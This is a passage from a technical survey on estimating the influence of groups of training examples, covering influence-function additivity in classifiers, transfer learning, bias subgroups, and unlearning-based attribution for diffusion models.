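Heo and colleagues add a different pair term. Basu and colleagues correct the estimate of how far the weights move, but the test loss also curves as the weights move, and this breaks additivity too. If $u_i=H^{-1}g_i$ is the predicted shift in the weights from removing example $i$, and $H_f$ is the Hessian of $f$, their estimate is

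$$\sum_{i\in G}\nabla f^\top u_i+\frac12\sum_{i\in G}\sum_{j\in G}u_i^\top H_f\,u_j$$

When two examples shift the weights in similar directions, the extra term for the pair is usually positive, so removing both raises the loss by more than the sum of their scores. If the shifts point in opposite directions, they partly cancel. In classifiers, similar images usually reinforce each other if they belong to the same class and cancel if they belong to different classes. A group made up of one whole class contains only same-class pairs, so the sum of its scores is especially likely to be too small.

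The same redundancy causes problems when people use scores to choose training data. Heo and colleagues selected digits from a pool of 5,000 candidates to train a small network. When they took the highest-scoring candidates, small selections came from only a few classes, and the network did worse than one trained on a random selection. With the pair term, the selections were about as varied as random ones and gave better results.

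### Finding the most influential group

If scores added up exactly, we could find the most influential group of $k$ examples by taking the $k$ highest scores. Hu and colleagues prove that this method can fail even in linear regression. It can fail for $k=1$, because the influence function omits the factor $1/(1-h_i)$ and therefore underrates unusual examples with high leverage.

It can also fail when every single score is exact. Let $A_i$ and $A_j$ be the true effects of removing two examples separately. The effect of removing both is

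$$A_{ij}=\frac{(1-h_{ii})(1-h_{jj})(A_i+A_j)+h_{ij}\,c_{ij}}{(1-h_{ii})(1-h_{jj})-h_{ij}^2}$$

The number $h_{ij}$ measures how much one example's label affects the model's prediction for the other, and $c_{ij}$ depends on the test example and on the model's errors on the two training examples. If $h_{ij}=0$, the pair's effect is exactly the sum of its members' scores. Otherwise, the smaller denominator can amplify the effect, as it does when the two examples are copies, or the term with $c_{ij}$ can reduce it.

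The reduction can be large enough that removing two examples changes the prediction less than removing one of them. For example, if $h_{ii}=h_{jj}=0.2$, $h_{ij}=-0.15$ and $c_{ij}=0.88$, and the single effects are 1 and 0.1, both scores are positive and sum to 1.1, but removing the pair has an effect of only 0.93. Once the more influential example is gone, removing the other moves the prediction slightly back.

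A partial solution is to remove the top example, refit the model, score the remaining examples again, and repeat. Hu and colleagues found that this changed predictions more than taking the top scores all at once, for every group size they tried. They tested linear and logistic regression and a small neural network trained on MNIST. But the method still misses copies if each has a modest effect while the others are present, because it chooses some other example first and never reverses a choice. It also requires refitting the model up to $k$ times, which loses much of the computational advantage of single-image scores.

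### Deep networks

The derivation assumes that training finds a single best set of weights and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Neither is true of deep networks, and $H$ is too large to invert exactly, so the individual scores may be wrong even before they are added.

In early work, Basu and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on MNIST and found no significant correlation between estimated and actual group effects, either for random groups or for groups from one class. Their second-order term improved the estimates only slightly. Because the network was small, such estimates seemed unlikely to work for larger ones.

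Heo and colleagues found more varied results when they compared estimates with retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, including ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. They chose groups of similar examples. The rank correlation between first-order sums and retraining results ranged from high on MNIST to near zero on the harder combinations. Adding their own pair term gave the highest correlation in all six cases, an increase of up to 0.67, while the term from Basu and colleagues was unstable. A likely reason is that the best weights of a deep network don't change smoothly as the group counts for less in training.

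*MAGIC* suggests that much of the error in predicting a group's influence in deep networks comes from inaccurate individual scores rather than from adding them up. Its scores are metagradients, which it computes exactly by working backwards through training. The researchers removed random sets of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and retrained ResNet-9 each time with the same randomness. The rank correlation between predicted and actual test losses was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for earlier methods. The earlier methods also add up their scores, so addition is unlikely to be the main problem.

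But random groups are the easiest case for a sum. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images from all ten classes, and a model can learn nearly everything in them from the 49,500 that remain. Even for random groups, the predictions became less accurate as the share removed rose towards 20%. Removing an entire class takes out 10% of the data and leaves no examples of that class. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in an example's weight must not make the metagradient change sharply. Standard training often has to be modified to meet this requirement.

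*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* reduces the computation needed for metagradients when there are many test images. One pass backwards through training can measure a weighted combination of several test losses, and the method approximately reconstructs the separate scores from a limited number of these passes. It still makes predictions by summing scores, and it again uses random subsets to measure accuracy. Its measure, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the summed scores and the actual outputs of models trained on those subsets. Hu and colleagues question whether a high correlation shows that a method is better or only that it fits the assumption that influences add up.

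A sum can also hide how much the members of a group differ, which is the subject of *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026). Its main comparisons use a proximal Bregman response function rather than networks retrained from scratch. This function adjusts the trained network to reflect the group's removal while keeping it close to its original weights and outputs. That is a reasonable way to test an approximation around one trained network, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a new network without the group.

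A fairly simple experiment is missing, in which one could add up the *MAGIC* scores over each CIFAR-10 class and compare the sums with ten retrainings, each without one class and with the same randomness. Scoring one test image takes about 15 minutes on a single A100 chip, so the experiment would need only modest compute. The result would apply only to classifiers; summed or averaged scores for diffusion models need their own comparison with retraining.

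## What has group attribution shown about image classifiers?

Removing a whole class from a classifier's training data also removes its label. If we remove every cat, the network never learns to answer "cat", so it gets every test photograph of a cat wrong. The class therefore has an enormous influence on those photographs, but we can predict this without an experiment.

*Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps* (2026) reports both this trivial effect and a more informative one. Its models perform segmentation, which means labelling each pixel of an image with the class it belongs to. Each class is scored from 0 to 100 by how well its predicted area overlaps the true one. Removing one name from the training list lowered that class's score by 39 to 86 points in the four cases tested. But removing "sky" raised the average over all classes from 20.5 to 46.9, because the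 model had been labelling large parts of other things as sky.

The labels a classifier gives to images of a missing class can also be informative. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a CIFAR-10 classifier that had unlearned automobiles labelled many of them as trucks and a few as ships. A model retrained without automobiles made similar mistakes. In CIFAR-100, unlearning willow trees cut the accuracy on maple trees from 73% to 47%. This drop is probably a side effect of the unlearning method, since a network trained without willows has one fewer tree class to confuse with maples.

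The more useful experiments therefore measure how a group affects other classes or a later task with new labels, or use groups that contain examples with different labels.

### Batching the gradients

Ley and colleagues score groups mainly to save time. An influence function needs the gradient of every training image's loss, so 50,000 images take 50,000 separate forward and backward passes. But the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so if we run a whole group as one batch and add up the losses, one backward pass gives the group's total gradient, and $k$ groups need only $k$ passes.

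One of the methods they speed up this way is TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020. A training step on example $i$ moves the weights by $-\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the step size, so it changes the loss $f$ on a test image by about $-\eta\,\nabla f^\top g_i$. TracIn sums $\eta\,\nabla f^\top g_i$ over several saved versions of the network, so an example scores highly if training on it lowered the test loss. Because TracIn uses several versions, Deng and colleagues class it with the methods that follow a model through training. Ley and colleagues used only the final version, which reduces TracIn to an influence function without the Hessian.

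On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a common image network, putting images in groups of 1,024 reduced the time for TracIn from about 490 seconds to 35. On MNIST, the time fell from 311 seconds to under 7. The speedup is far less than 1,024-fold because every image still has to go through the network, and a chip can process only so many at once. The speedup is even smaller when computing gradients isn't the main bottleneck. With LiSSA, an iterative way of estimating the effect of the inverse Hessian, the time on CIFAR-10 fell only from 827 seconds to 443.

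For TracIn and ordinary influence functions, scoring a group in one batch gives exactly the same number as adding up its members' scores, so batching is faster but no more accurate. When Heo and colleagues compared scores with the results of retraining, TracIn did about as well as influence functions, so it also barely tracked the real effects in the harder settings.

### Random groups and gradient clusters

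Ley and colleagues compared random groups with their three kinds of k-means cluster, based on raw pixels, internal representations and gradients, with group sizes from 1 to 1,024. For each grouping, they removed the highest-scoring groups until 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images were gone, then retrained the classifier. A larger drop in test accuracy meant that the scores were better at identifying important images.

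Gradient clusters did best in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, clusters of 4, 16 or 64 images did roughly as well as single images in much less time. But removing a fifth of CIFAR-10 in groups of 64 means removing about 156 groups at once, so the test measures how good the ranking is as a whole, not how accurate any one group's score is.

Random groups did worse because about half the members of even the top groups of 64 had negative individual scores. MNIST's 60,000 training digits make about 940 such groups. If half of all digits had positive scores and all scores were equal in magnitude, the top group would have about 45 positive members by chance. The more even split observed suggests that a few images with very large scores put a group at the top, and that its other members were close to a random sample.

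In the top gradient cluster of 64, every member had a positive score. An image's score is a fixed linear function of its gradient, so images with similar gradients get similar scores, usually with the same sign. Ley and colleagues clustered the gradient with respect to the activations of the last hidden layer. In a standard classifier this gradient is

$$W^\top(p-y)$$

where $W$ contains the weights of the output layer, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $y$ a 1 for the image's label and 0 for every other class. Two images therefore fall into the same cluster if they have the same label and the network makes the same kind of mistake on them, even if they look nothing alike. This may also have made the clusters look better in the retraining test. If the top clusters share a label, removing them could take out much of one class, and accuracy would fall for the trivial reason.

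*Groups Don't Move as One* took 100 random groups, each containing 10% of MNIST, and split each into two parts by clustering the examples by their estimated effects on the weights. It then estimated each part's influence on each of the ten digit classes. In one group examined closely, the two parts pushed several classes in opposite directions. Across all 100 groups, the effects of the two parts were typically almost unrelated, with a median cosine similarity of −0.03, where 1 would mean the same pattern and −1 the opposite one.

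### Pruning

If a score identifies unimportant data, we should be able to delete the lowest-scoring images without losing much accuracy. Ley and colleagues pruned CIFAR-10 in this way, using single scores or groups of 1,024, and retrained. One of the three methods, labelled Fisher here, replaces the Hessian with a matrix built from gradients. The test accuracies were:

| Images removed | TracIn, single | TracIn, groups | Fisher, single | Fisher, groups | LiSSA, single | LiSSA, groups |
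|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 89.9% | 92.1% | 90.9% | 92.1% | 90.1% | 92.0% |
| 50% | 84.4% | 90.7% | 89.0% | 90.6% | 88.1% | 90.7% |
| 75% | 74.4% | 87.5% | 86.9% | 87.6% | 83.4% | 87.5% |

With 75% of the images removed, group scores beat single scores by 13 points for TracIn, but by less than one point for the Fisher version. The large TracIn gap therefore comes partly from how badly its single scores do at this task. TracIn's group scores are sums of its single scores, so their advantage must come from removing images in blocks, not from better estimates.

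Redundancy is a likely explanation. Heo and colleagues found that the digits with the highest single scores came from only a few classes, and pruning by single scores keeps the highest-scoring images. Ley and colleagues' results on another dataset, of credit applications, fit this explanation. After they removed 75% of the applications by single TracIn scores, three different models all had an accuracy of 47.9% on a yes-or-no question, as we would expect if each model gave every applicant the same answer.

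The group scores may not contribute much. All three methods reach almost the same accuracy with groups, so the choice of score hardly seems to matter at this size. Removing 75% of the images at random might work just as well, but Ley and colleagues give no results for that.

### Wrong labels

They also changed some of the training labels at random, trained a classifier on the result, and then checked the images in order, starting with the lowest-scoring groups. The measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of wrong labels found against the share of images checked. Checking in random order gives about 0.5:

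| | Single images | Groups of 64 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TracIn | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| CIFAR-10, LiSSA | 0.656 | 0.678 | 0.685 |
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 0.630 | 0.573 | 0.569 |
| MNIST, TracIn | 0.637 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
| MNIST, LiSSA | 0.640 | 0.639 | 0.534 |

On CIFAR-10, grouping helped two of these methods slightly and hurt the third. On MNIST, groups of 64 did as well as single images with TracIn and LiSSA, but groups of 256 were little better than chance. A fourth method, TRAK, compresses gradients with random projections and averages over several models. Its score stayed near 0.5 on both datasets, possibly because Ley and colleagues averaged over only ten models.

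In principle, gradient clusters are well suited to finding wrong labels. A dog image labelled "cat" should end up among other images labelled "cat" that the network classifies as dogs, so the wrong labels should collect in the same clusters. This fails if the network has memorised the wrong labels, because $p-y$ is then close to zero for those images too.

### Source classes in transfer learning

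Transfer learning avoids the problem with labels. Researchers train a network on a large source dataset, then replace its last layer and train the new layer on a different task. The source labels disappear with the old layer, so a source class can affect the new task only through the features the network learned from it.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, measured how each of the 1,000 classes of ImageNet affects 11 later tasks. They suspected that removing one class at a time would have too little effect. ImageNet has over 100 dog breeds, for example, and a network can learn what dogs look like without any particular one. They instead trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of the classes, and transferred all of them. The influence of class $C$ on a test image $t$ is

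$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(t)\mid C\text{ included}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(t)\mid C\text{ left out}\big]$$

where $f(t)$ is the probability that the transferred network gives the correct label. As in Feldman and Zhang's experiment, every network helps to score every class. At about 30 minutes each, training the source networks would take 157 days on a single V100 chip.

Random halves don't solve the problem with the dogs, because a breed nearly always has about 50 other breeds beside it. Its score should therefore stay small even if dogs as a whole matter a great deal. Random subsets likewise don't solve the problem for the 20 lighthouse photographs.

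The most helpful classes for CIFAR-10 included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", which closely match two of its labels, while "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were harmful. Jain and colleagues removed the most harmful classes for each task and trained new networks. They compared the results with networks trained only on ImageNet classes that a dictionary of word meanings links to the labels of the later task. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over ten runs:

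| Later task | All of ImageNet | Without the most harmful classes | Only related classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 83.6% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4% | 61.5% | 55.2% |
| Breeds of pets | 83.4% | 87.6% | 87.2% |
| Food | 56.2% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| Flowers | 82.9% | 82.9% | not tested |

On most tasks the gain was about a point or less. These gains may be slightly too high because they come from whichever number of removed classes gave the best result. Choosing classes by their meaning worked only for pets. Some of the losses probably occurred because the related classes contain far fewer images than all of ImageNet. But a network evidently also learns useful features from classes unrelated to the later task.

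A class can help a task overall and still worsen predictions on particular images. "Sorrel horse" was among the most helpful classes for CIFAR-10, but it had a strong negative influence on one photograph of a dog, which the transferred network often mistook for a horse. Without this class, the network labelled the dog correctly more often.

Jain and colleagues tested whether this works in general by leaving out 14 classes, one at a time, with 20 runs each. Among the 26 images on which one of these classes had the strongest negative influence, 16 were classified correctly more often after its removal, 9 less often and one equally often. If improvement and decline were equally likely, at least 16 of the 25 images that changed would improve about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence. In a larger set of 112 images, 53% improved and 34% got worse. Removing a class also removes useful training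 images, and that loss can outweigh the benefit.

The scores also show that networks learn more from a class than the concept it names. Jain and colleagues looked for ostriches among the birds of CIFAR-10, which has no ostrich label, by finding the images that ImageNet's "ostrich" class helped most. These did look like ostriches. The "starfish" class, which has no counterpart in CIFAR-10, mostly influenced images with a similar shape, and "rapeseed" influenced yellow-green ones.

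Class scores cannot identify which individual source images cause problems, so Jain and colleagues trained another 71,828 networks on random subsets of images to score each image separately. The most helpful images were often copies of CIFAR-10 test images that had leaked into ImageNet. Many of the most harmful were mislabelled or misleading. One harmful image showed a flying lawnmower, which made a similarly shaped aeroplane harder to recognise.

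The class scores also depend on the task. Jain and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 scores to choose which classes to remove for other tasks. This worked better than removing classes at random, but much less well than using scores computed for those tasks. The scores carried over fairly well to a larger network, ResNet-50.

### Tracing bias to subgroups

Attribution can also show which training images make a classifier unreliable for some people. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to label faces in celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset as young or old. In their training set, most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. The classifier apparently relied on gender to judge age, and its accuracy was only 56.7% on the group where it did worst.

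They used TRAK, this time with 100 models, to estimate how each training image affects each of the four combinations of age and gender. If $\tau_i(g)$ is the effect of image $i$ on group $g$, and $\ell_g$ is the classifier's average loss on that group, the image's score is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}\,\tau_i(g)}{\sum_g e^{\ell_g}}$$

The exponential gives the most weight to the groups on which the classifier does worst. Removing the images with negative scores, roughly 10,000 out of 50,000, raised the worst-group accuracy to 75.6%. Making the four groups the same size required removing 30,000 images and gave a worst-group accuracy of only 68.5%.

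To find patterns among the harmful images, the researchers averaged the scores for each combination of an age label and another feature recorded in CelebA, such as hair colour or glasses. The five worst combinations were young people with grey or blond hair, and old people with stubble, bushy eyebrows or sideburns. Removing every image in these five groups raised the worst-group accuracy to 68.4%, less than removing selected images did. Whole groups presumably contain many useful photographs too, though the two removals may also differ in how many images they took out.

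Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues found labelling errors in many of the images from these groups. Their example is an error in the hair label, which records platinum blond hair as grey. The classifier learns only from the age label, so this error can't have misled it, but it does make "young people with grey hair" a partly inaccurate name for the group.

More recent studies look for groups that nobody has annotated. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a red square to training photographs of sheep but not to the test photographs. For a misclassified test image, the training images with the most similar gradients were sheep with the square. This is encouraging, although the researchers had planted the bias and knew what to look for. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) separates images that are easy for a classifier from those that are hard. For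 a set of harmless skin lesions, the easy group contained images where the network focused on a coloured marker ring around the lesion and largely ignored the lesion itself. This identifies the misleading cue, but measuring the influence of those images would require retraining without them.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) groups training examples by when the model saw them. It divides training into ten stages and scores each stage by estimating how the model would have turned out if it had skipped that stage. On CelebA and other datasets, the researchers used these scores to locate the stages where a shortcut developed, and the estimates correlated strongly with the results of retraining. A stage's score combines the effect of its images with the effect of when the model saw them, so it can't replace a score for the images alone.

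### When a subgroup's influence stays within it

Whether a subgroup's images affect other subgroups depends on whether the network can tell them apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) explains this for medical images by splitting the prediction of a disease $y$ from an image $x$ by subgroup $a$:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,a)$$

Suppose one subgroup has wrong labels. If an image clearly shows its subgroup, $p(a\mid x)$ is close to 0 or 1, and the network can learn the wrong rule for the mislabeled subgroup alone. Otherwise it has to apply the same mixture of rules to all subgroups, so the wrong labels also cause errors on the others.

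An experiment on mammograms supports this. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) trained networks to classify breast density in images from three manufacturers' scanners. In some runs, one manufacturer's images were given wrong labels. For the less common manufacturers, this mainly changed how the network represented that manufacturer's own images. When a random third of all images was mislabeled instead, the representations changed in the same way for all three random thirds. The experiment corrupted labels rather than removing images, but the same reasoning should apply to removal. A group score measured on an overall test set could then miss a subgroup whose images matter a great deal, but only to people in that subgroup.

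### Meaningful groups and fast groups

Gradient clusters are quick to score, and their members tend to have effects in the same direction. However, the clusters have no names, and summed scores are least reliable for groups whose members are so similar. An engineer can use a named group, such as "old people with sideburns", to decide which labels to check or which photographs to collect, but its members may have opposing effects. None of these studies scores both kinds of group on the same classifier and compares each group's score with the results of retraining.

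According to *Groups Don't Move as One*, Badó and Fenech's *Clustered Influence Functions* (2026) clusters compressed gradients and does the slow Hessian calculation once for each cluster. To score any other set of images, such as one supplier's photographs, the method combines the stored results, weighting each cluster by the share of those images that belong to it. This makes meaningful groups quick to score, but the result still approximates a sum of individual image scores, so it has the same weakness when a group contains many similar images.

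## How is a group's influence on a generated image estimated?

For a generated picture, the retrained reference is the picture's ELBO under the full model minus its ELBO under a model retrained without the group. Retraining once per group takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried four main ways to avoid it: comparing the picture with each group's images, pooling the gradient scores of single images, making the model unlearn the picture, and making it unlearn the group. Watermarking the groups before training gives a different kind of answer.

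### Similarity in CLIP's embedding space

CLIP is a network, trained on captioned images, that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Images that would suit similar captions get similar embeddings. Murata and colleagues use CLIP as a baseline, scoring each group by the cosine of the angle between the average embedding of its images and the embedding of the generated image. They averaged 100 images per class for CIFAR-10 and all 400 images per style for UnlearnCanvas. Scoring every generated image took less than a minute.

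A group's score is defined as the average cosine between the generated image's embedding and the embedding of each image in the group. A slightly different version uses the cosine between the generated image's embedding and the group's average embedding. If all embeddings have length 1, the first score equals the second multiplied by the length of the average embedding, which is shorter for a varied group. Suppose a uniform group has an average cosine of 0.60 and an average embedding of length 0.9, while a varied group has 0.55 and 0.7. The uniform group scores higher on the first version, by 0.60 to 0.55, but the varied group scores higher on the second, by 0.79 to 0.67.

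Neither version uses the generator, so a group gets the same score whether or not the generator was trained on it. Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues (2024) object in *ProMark* that similarity methods can find close matches among images that were never in the training set.

*Training Data Attribution for Image Generation using Ontology-Aligned Knowledge Graphs* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2025) compares descriptions of images instead of embeddings. It uses a language model that accepts images to list what each image contains as linked facts, then looks for training images whose facts match those of the generated image. This makes it easier to see why two images match, but the method still measures resemblance.

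### Gradient scores pooled by group

An influence function scores training example $i$ by $\nabla f^\top H^{-1}g_i$. For a diffusion model, $f$ can be the noise-prediction loss on the generated picture, but the Hessian $H$ is too large to compute. The Hessian of a CIFAR-10 generator with 35.7 million weights would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, make the problem smaller. They treat the network as linear near its final weights and multiply every gradient of $f$ by the same random matrix. This shortens the gradients but roughly preserves the inner products between them. If $\phi$ is the shortened gradient for the generated picture and $\phi_i$ the one for training image $i$, the score is

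$$\phi^\top\Big(\sum_j\phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i\,q_i$$

The matrix in the middle replaces the Hessian. In a classifier, $q_i$ is one minus the probability of the correct label, so images that the model already labels correctly with high confidence have little effect on the estimate. For a diffusion model with $f$ as the training loss, $q_i$ is 1. Murata and colleagues shortened each gradient to 32,768 numbers, so the matrix has about 1.1 billion entries and fits on one chip.

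The original method also averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, and sets small scores to zero. Training on subsets helps when an image has only a few near-duplicates. But according to *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models* (2024), the usual shortcut for diffusion models is to use only the model trained on the full dataset, which loses this benefit.

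Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found by accident that TRAK works better on diffusion models when it uses the gradient of something other than the training loss. The training loss compares the predicted noise with the true noise. Their variant, D-TRAK, uses the gradient of $\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$, the squared size of the predicted noise, which ignores whether the prediction is correct. On generated images from a model trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, this raised the linear datamodeling score from about 15% to 24%. They had no satisfactory explanation for the improvement.

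Lin, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Attribution Score*, suggest one. Two models can have the same loss on a picture and still predict different noise, because their errors can point in different directions. Dropping the true noise from the formula removes part of this problem, but squaring still reduces a whole image of predicted noise to a single number. Their own method, DAS, therefore estimates how far the prediction itself would move if we removed image $i$:

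$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\varepsilon_{\theta_{\setminus i}}(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

Multiplying the change in the weights by the gradient of the network's output approximates the difference inside the norm. A Newton step estimates the change in the weights, and for a single image this estimate includes the leverage factor $1/(1-h_i)$.

To test the idea, Lin and colleagues generated 60 images, removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model, and generated the images again from the same starting noise. The change in the images correlated at 0.49 with the change in the predicted noise and at 0.26 with the change in the loss. They also describe a model of cats and dogs that, after the cats are removed from its training data, draws a dog in place of a cat with little change in the loss. That seems right for the loss on the new dog picture, but the loss on the original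 cat picture should be higher for a model trained without cats, and an ELBO difference measures this second change.

TRAK, D-TRAK and DAS score individual training images rather than groups, so Murata and colleagues combined the scores within each class. They summed the scores for TRAK and D-TRAK and averaged them for DAS. Sums and means rank the classes identically because every CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. Using each class's highest or median score instead made DAS agree less often with retraining.

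Summing DAS scores over a group can misstate the group's effect, because each score is a squared distance. Squared distances are never negative, so the scores can't be used to tell images that helped from images that hurt. They also aren't additive. If removing image $i$ shifts the predicted noise by $v_i$, and the shifts add up, then removing the whole group moves the prediction by a squared distance of $\lVert\sum_i v_i\rVert^2$, but the summed score is $\sum_i\lVert v_i\rVert^2$. The sum is too low for 100 images with identical shifts of length 1, where the group's effect is 10,000 and the summed score is 100. It is too high for two such images with opposite shifts, where the group's effect is zero and the summed score is 2.

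Most of the computation goes into the gradients. Preparing them for 50,000 images took between 24 and 29 hours, depending on the method. Running a whole group as one batch, as Ley and colleagues did for classifiers, would not avoid this work, because the matrix in the middle of the formula needs each image's own gradient. Lin and colleagues suggest using CLIP to pick the 1,000 training images most similar to the picture and scoring the rest zero. That saves time, but a group whose images look unlike the picture would score zero regardless of what the model learned from them.

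Newer methods mostly make single-image scores faster or more specific. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) replaces the random matrix with a structured approximation of the curvature. It then trains a second network to reproduce the resulting rankings from the generator's internal activations instead of gradients. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) attributes one concept in a generated picture, such as colour or shape, rather than the whole picture. One of its tests counts the top-scoring training images as correct if they contain the concept. This checks whether the scores are plausible, but not whether the model would lose the concept without those images.

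### Unlearning the generated picture

Wang and colleagues make the model unlearn the generated image once, then check which training images it has also forgotten. This avoids removing each training image from the model in turn, which would take one unlearning run per image.

The method repeatedly moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss $L$ on the generated picture $\hat z$:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat z,\theta)$$

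Here $N$ is the number of training images and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how much each weight matters to the training data as a whole. Dividing by $F$ keeps changes to the important weights small, so the step removes the picture from the model without removing everything else it learned. The step changes only the weights that link the words of the prompt to parts of the image. Each training image's score is how much its loss rises.

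We can see why the reversal works by looking at one small step. The loss on a training image $z$ then rises by about

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla L(z)^\top F^{-1}\nabla L(\hat z)$$

The formula gives the same value if we swap $z$ and $\hat z$. So, for small steps, unlearning the generated image raises the loss on the training image as much as unlearning the training image would raise the loss on the generated image.

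Without $F$ to protect the other weights, removing the 500 highest-scoring images and retraining raised the loss on the picture no more than removing random images did. Wang and colleagues can also restrict unlearning to part of a picture. In a generated picture of a motorcycle beside a stop sign, they unlearned the pixels in a box around each object and got different training images for the two.

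To turn these scores into group scores, Murata and colleagues added up the rises in loss within each style. The sum measures how much worse the model does on the style after forgetting one picture, whereas LOGO measures how much worse it does on the picture when trained without the style. The two are symmetric only for small changes, and removing 400 images is not a small change. Wang and colleagues warn that their scores may miss interactions within groups. But the method should be good at finding near-duplicates. A model that has forgotten the lighthouse will do worse on all 20 photographs of it, so none of them should score zero just because the others exist.

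Each generated picture needs its own unlearning run, followed by a check of the training images. This took Murata and colleagues about 29 minutes per picture, even though they checked only 20 of the 400 images in each style. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* trains an embedding to reproduce the results of unlearning, so finding the influential images takes seconds.

### Unlearning the group

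Murata and colleagues instead make the full model unlearn each group in turn. Their method, GUDA, gives group $k$ the score

$$\text{GUDA}_k(x_0,c)=\text{ELBO}(x_0\mid c;\theta^{\text{full}})-\text{ELBO}(x_0\mid c;\theta^{\text{ul}}_{-k})$$

where $x_0$ is the picture, $c$ its prompt, if there is one, and $\theta^{\text{ul}}_{-k}$ the model after unlearning. This is the LOGO formula with the unlearned model in place of the retrained one. For each picture, both models receive the same noise at each noise level, so random differences in the noise mostly cancel. Once the unlearned models exist, we can use them to score any number of pictures.

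Two losses guide the unlearning. The first is a preserve loss, which keeps the model's predictions on the remaining data $\mathcal{D}_{-k}$ close to those of the full model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,c)\sim\mathcal{D}_{-k},\,t,\,\varepsilon}\,\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\theta^{\text{full}}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

The other is a forget loss, which removes what the group taught. A weighted sum of the two is the training objective.

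The forget loss for generators without prompts comes from *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which also explains why simpler methods fail. If we only continue training on the remaining images, nearly all the noisy examples lie near those images, so the model's behaviour near the removed ones hardly changes. If we instead raise the loss on the removed images, the model also tends to forget things it should keep.

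Their solution starts from the prediction that a retrained model should make. Suppose we add noise to an image from the removed group and get $x_t$. A model that has never seen the group has to explain $x_t$ as a noisy version of some other image. If it came from the retained image $x_r$, the noise must have been $(x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r)/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t=\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$. Many retained images are possible, and the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average over all of them:

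$$\bar\varepsilon_t(x_t)=\sum_r w_r\,\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r}{\sigma_t},\qquad w_r\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_r\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\Big)$$

The weights $w_r$ add up to 1 and shrink quickly with distance, so the nearest retained images dominate. The forget loss trains the model to make this prediction on noisy images from the removed group:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\sim\mathcal{D}_k,\,t,\,x_t}\,\lVert\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\bar\varepsilon_t(x_t)\rVert^2$$

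An example with one-pixel images shows how this redirects the model. Suppose the removed image has brightness 1 and the retained images have brightness 0.9 and −1. With $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}=0.8$, $\sigma_t=0.6$ and noise of 0.1, the removed image's noisy pixel is 0.86. A full model that has learned all three images perfectly averages over them and predicts noise of about 0.19, which gives an estimated brightness of 0.93, between the removed image and the nearest retained one. Without the removed image, the weights are 0.978 for the image at 0.9 and 0.022 for the one at −1. The new target is therefore noise of 0.289, which gives an estimated brightness of 0.86, close to the nearest retained image.

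### Why this should imitate retraining

Retraining without the group minimises the usual noise-prediction loss on the retained images. The lowest loss comes from predicting $\bar\varepsilon_t(x_t)$ for every noisy image $x_t$, so the forget loss and retraining have the same ideal solution. To make the two objectives equal as well, apart from a constant, we multiply each term of the forget loss by

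$$\frac{p_{\text{retained}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{removed}}(x_t)}$$

The density ratio is the probability density of $x_t$ when we add noise to a random retained image, divided by its density when we add noise to a random removed image. It corrects for drawing the noisy examples from the removed images instead of the retained ones. Murata and colleagues include this ratio in their derivation. Shi and colleagues state that their loss is equivalent to training on the retained images, but their printed loss omits the ratio, so the two losses have the same ideal solution but are not equal.

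The argument applies to an ideal network that predicts $\bar\varepsilon_t$ perfectly. Such a network would generate only copies of retained training images. Real generators make new images because their predictions are imperfect, and the theory doesn't establish whether an unlearned network and a retrained one make the same kinds of errors.

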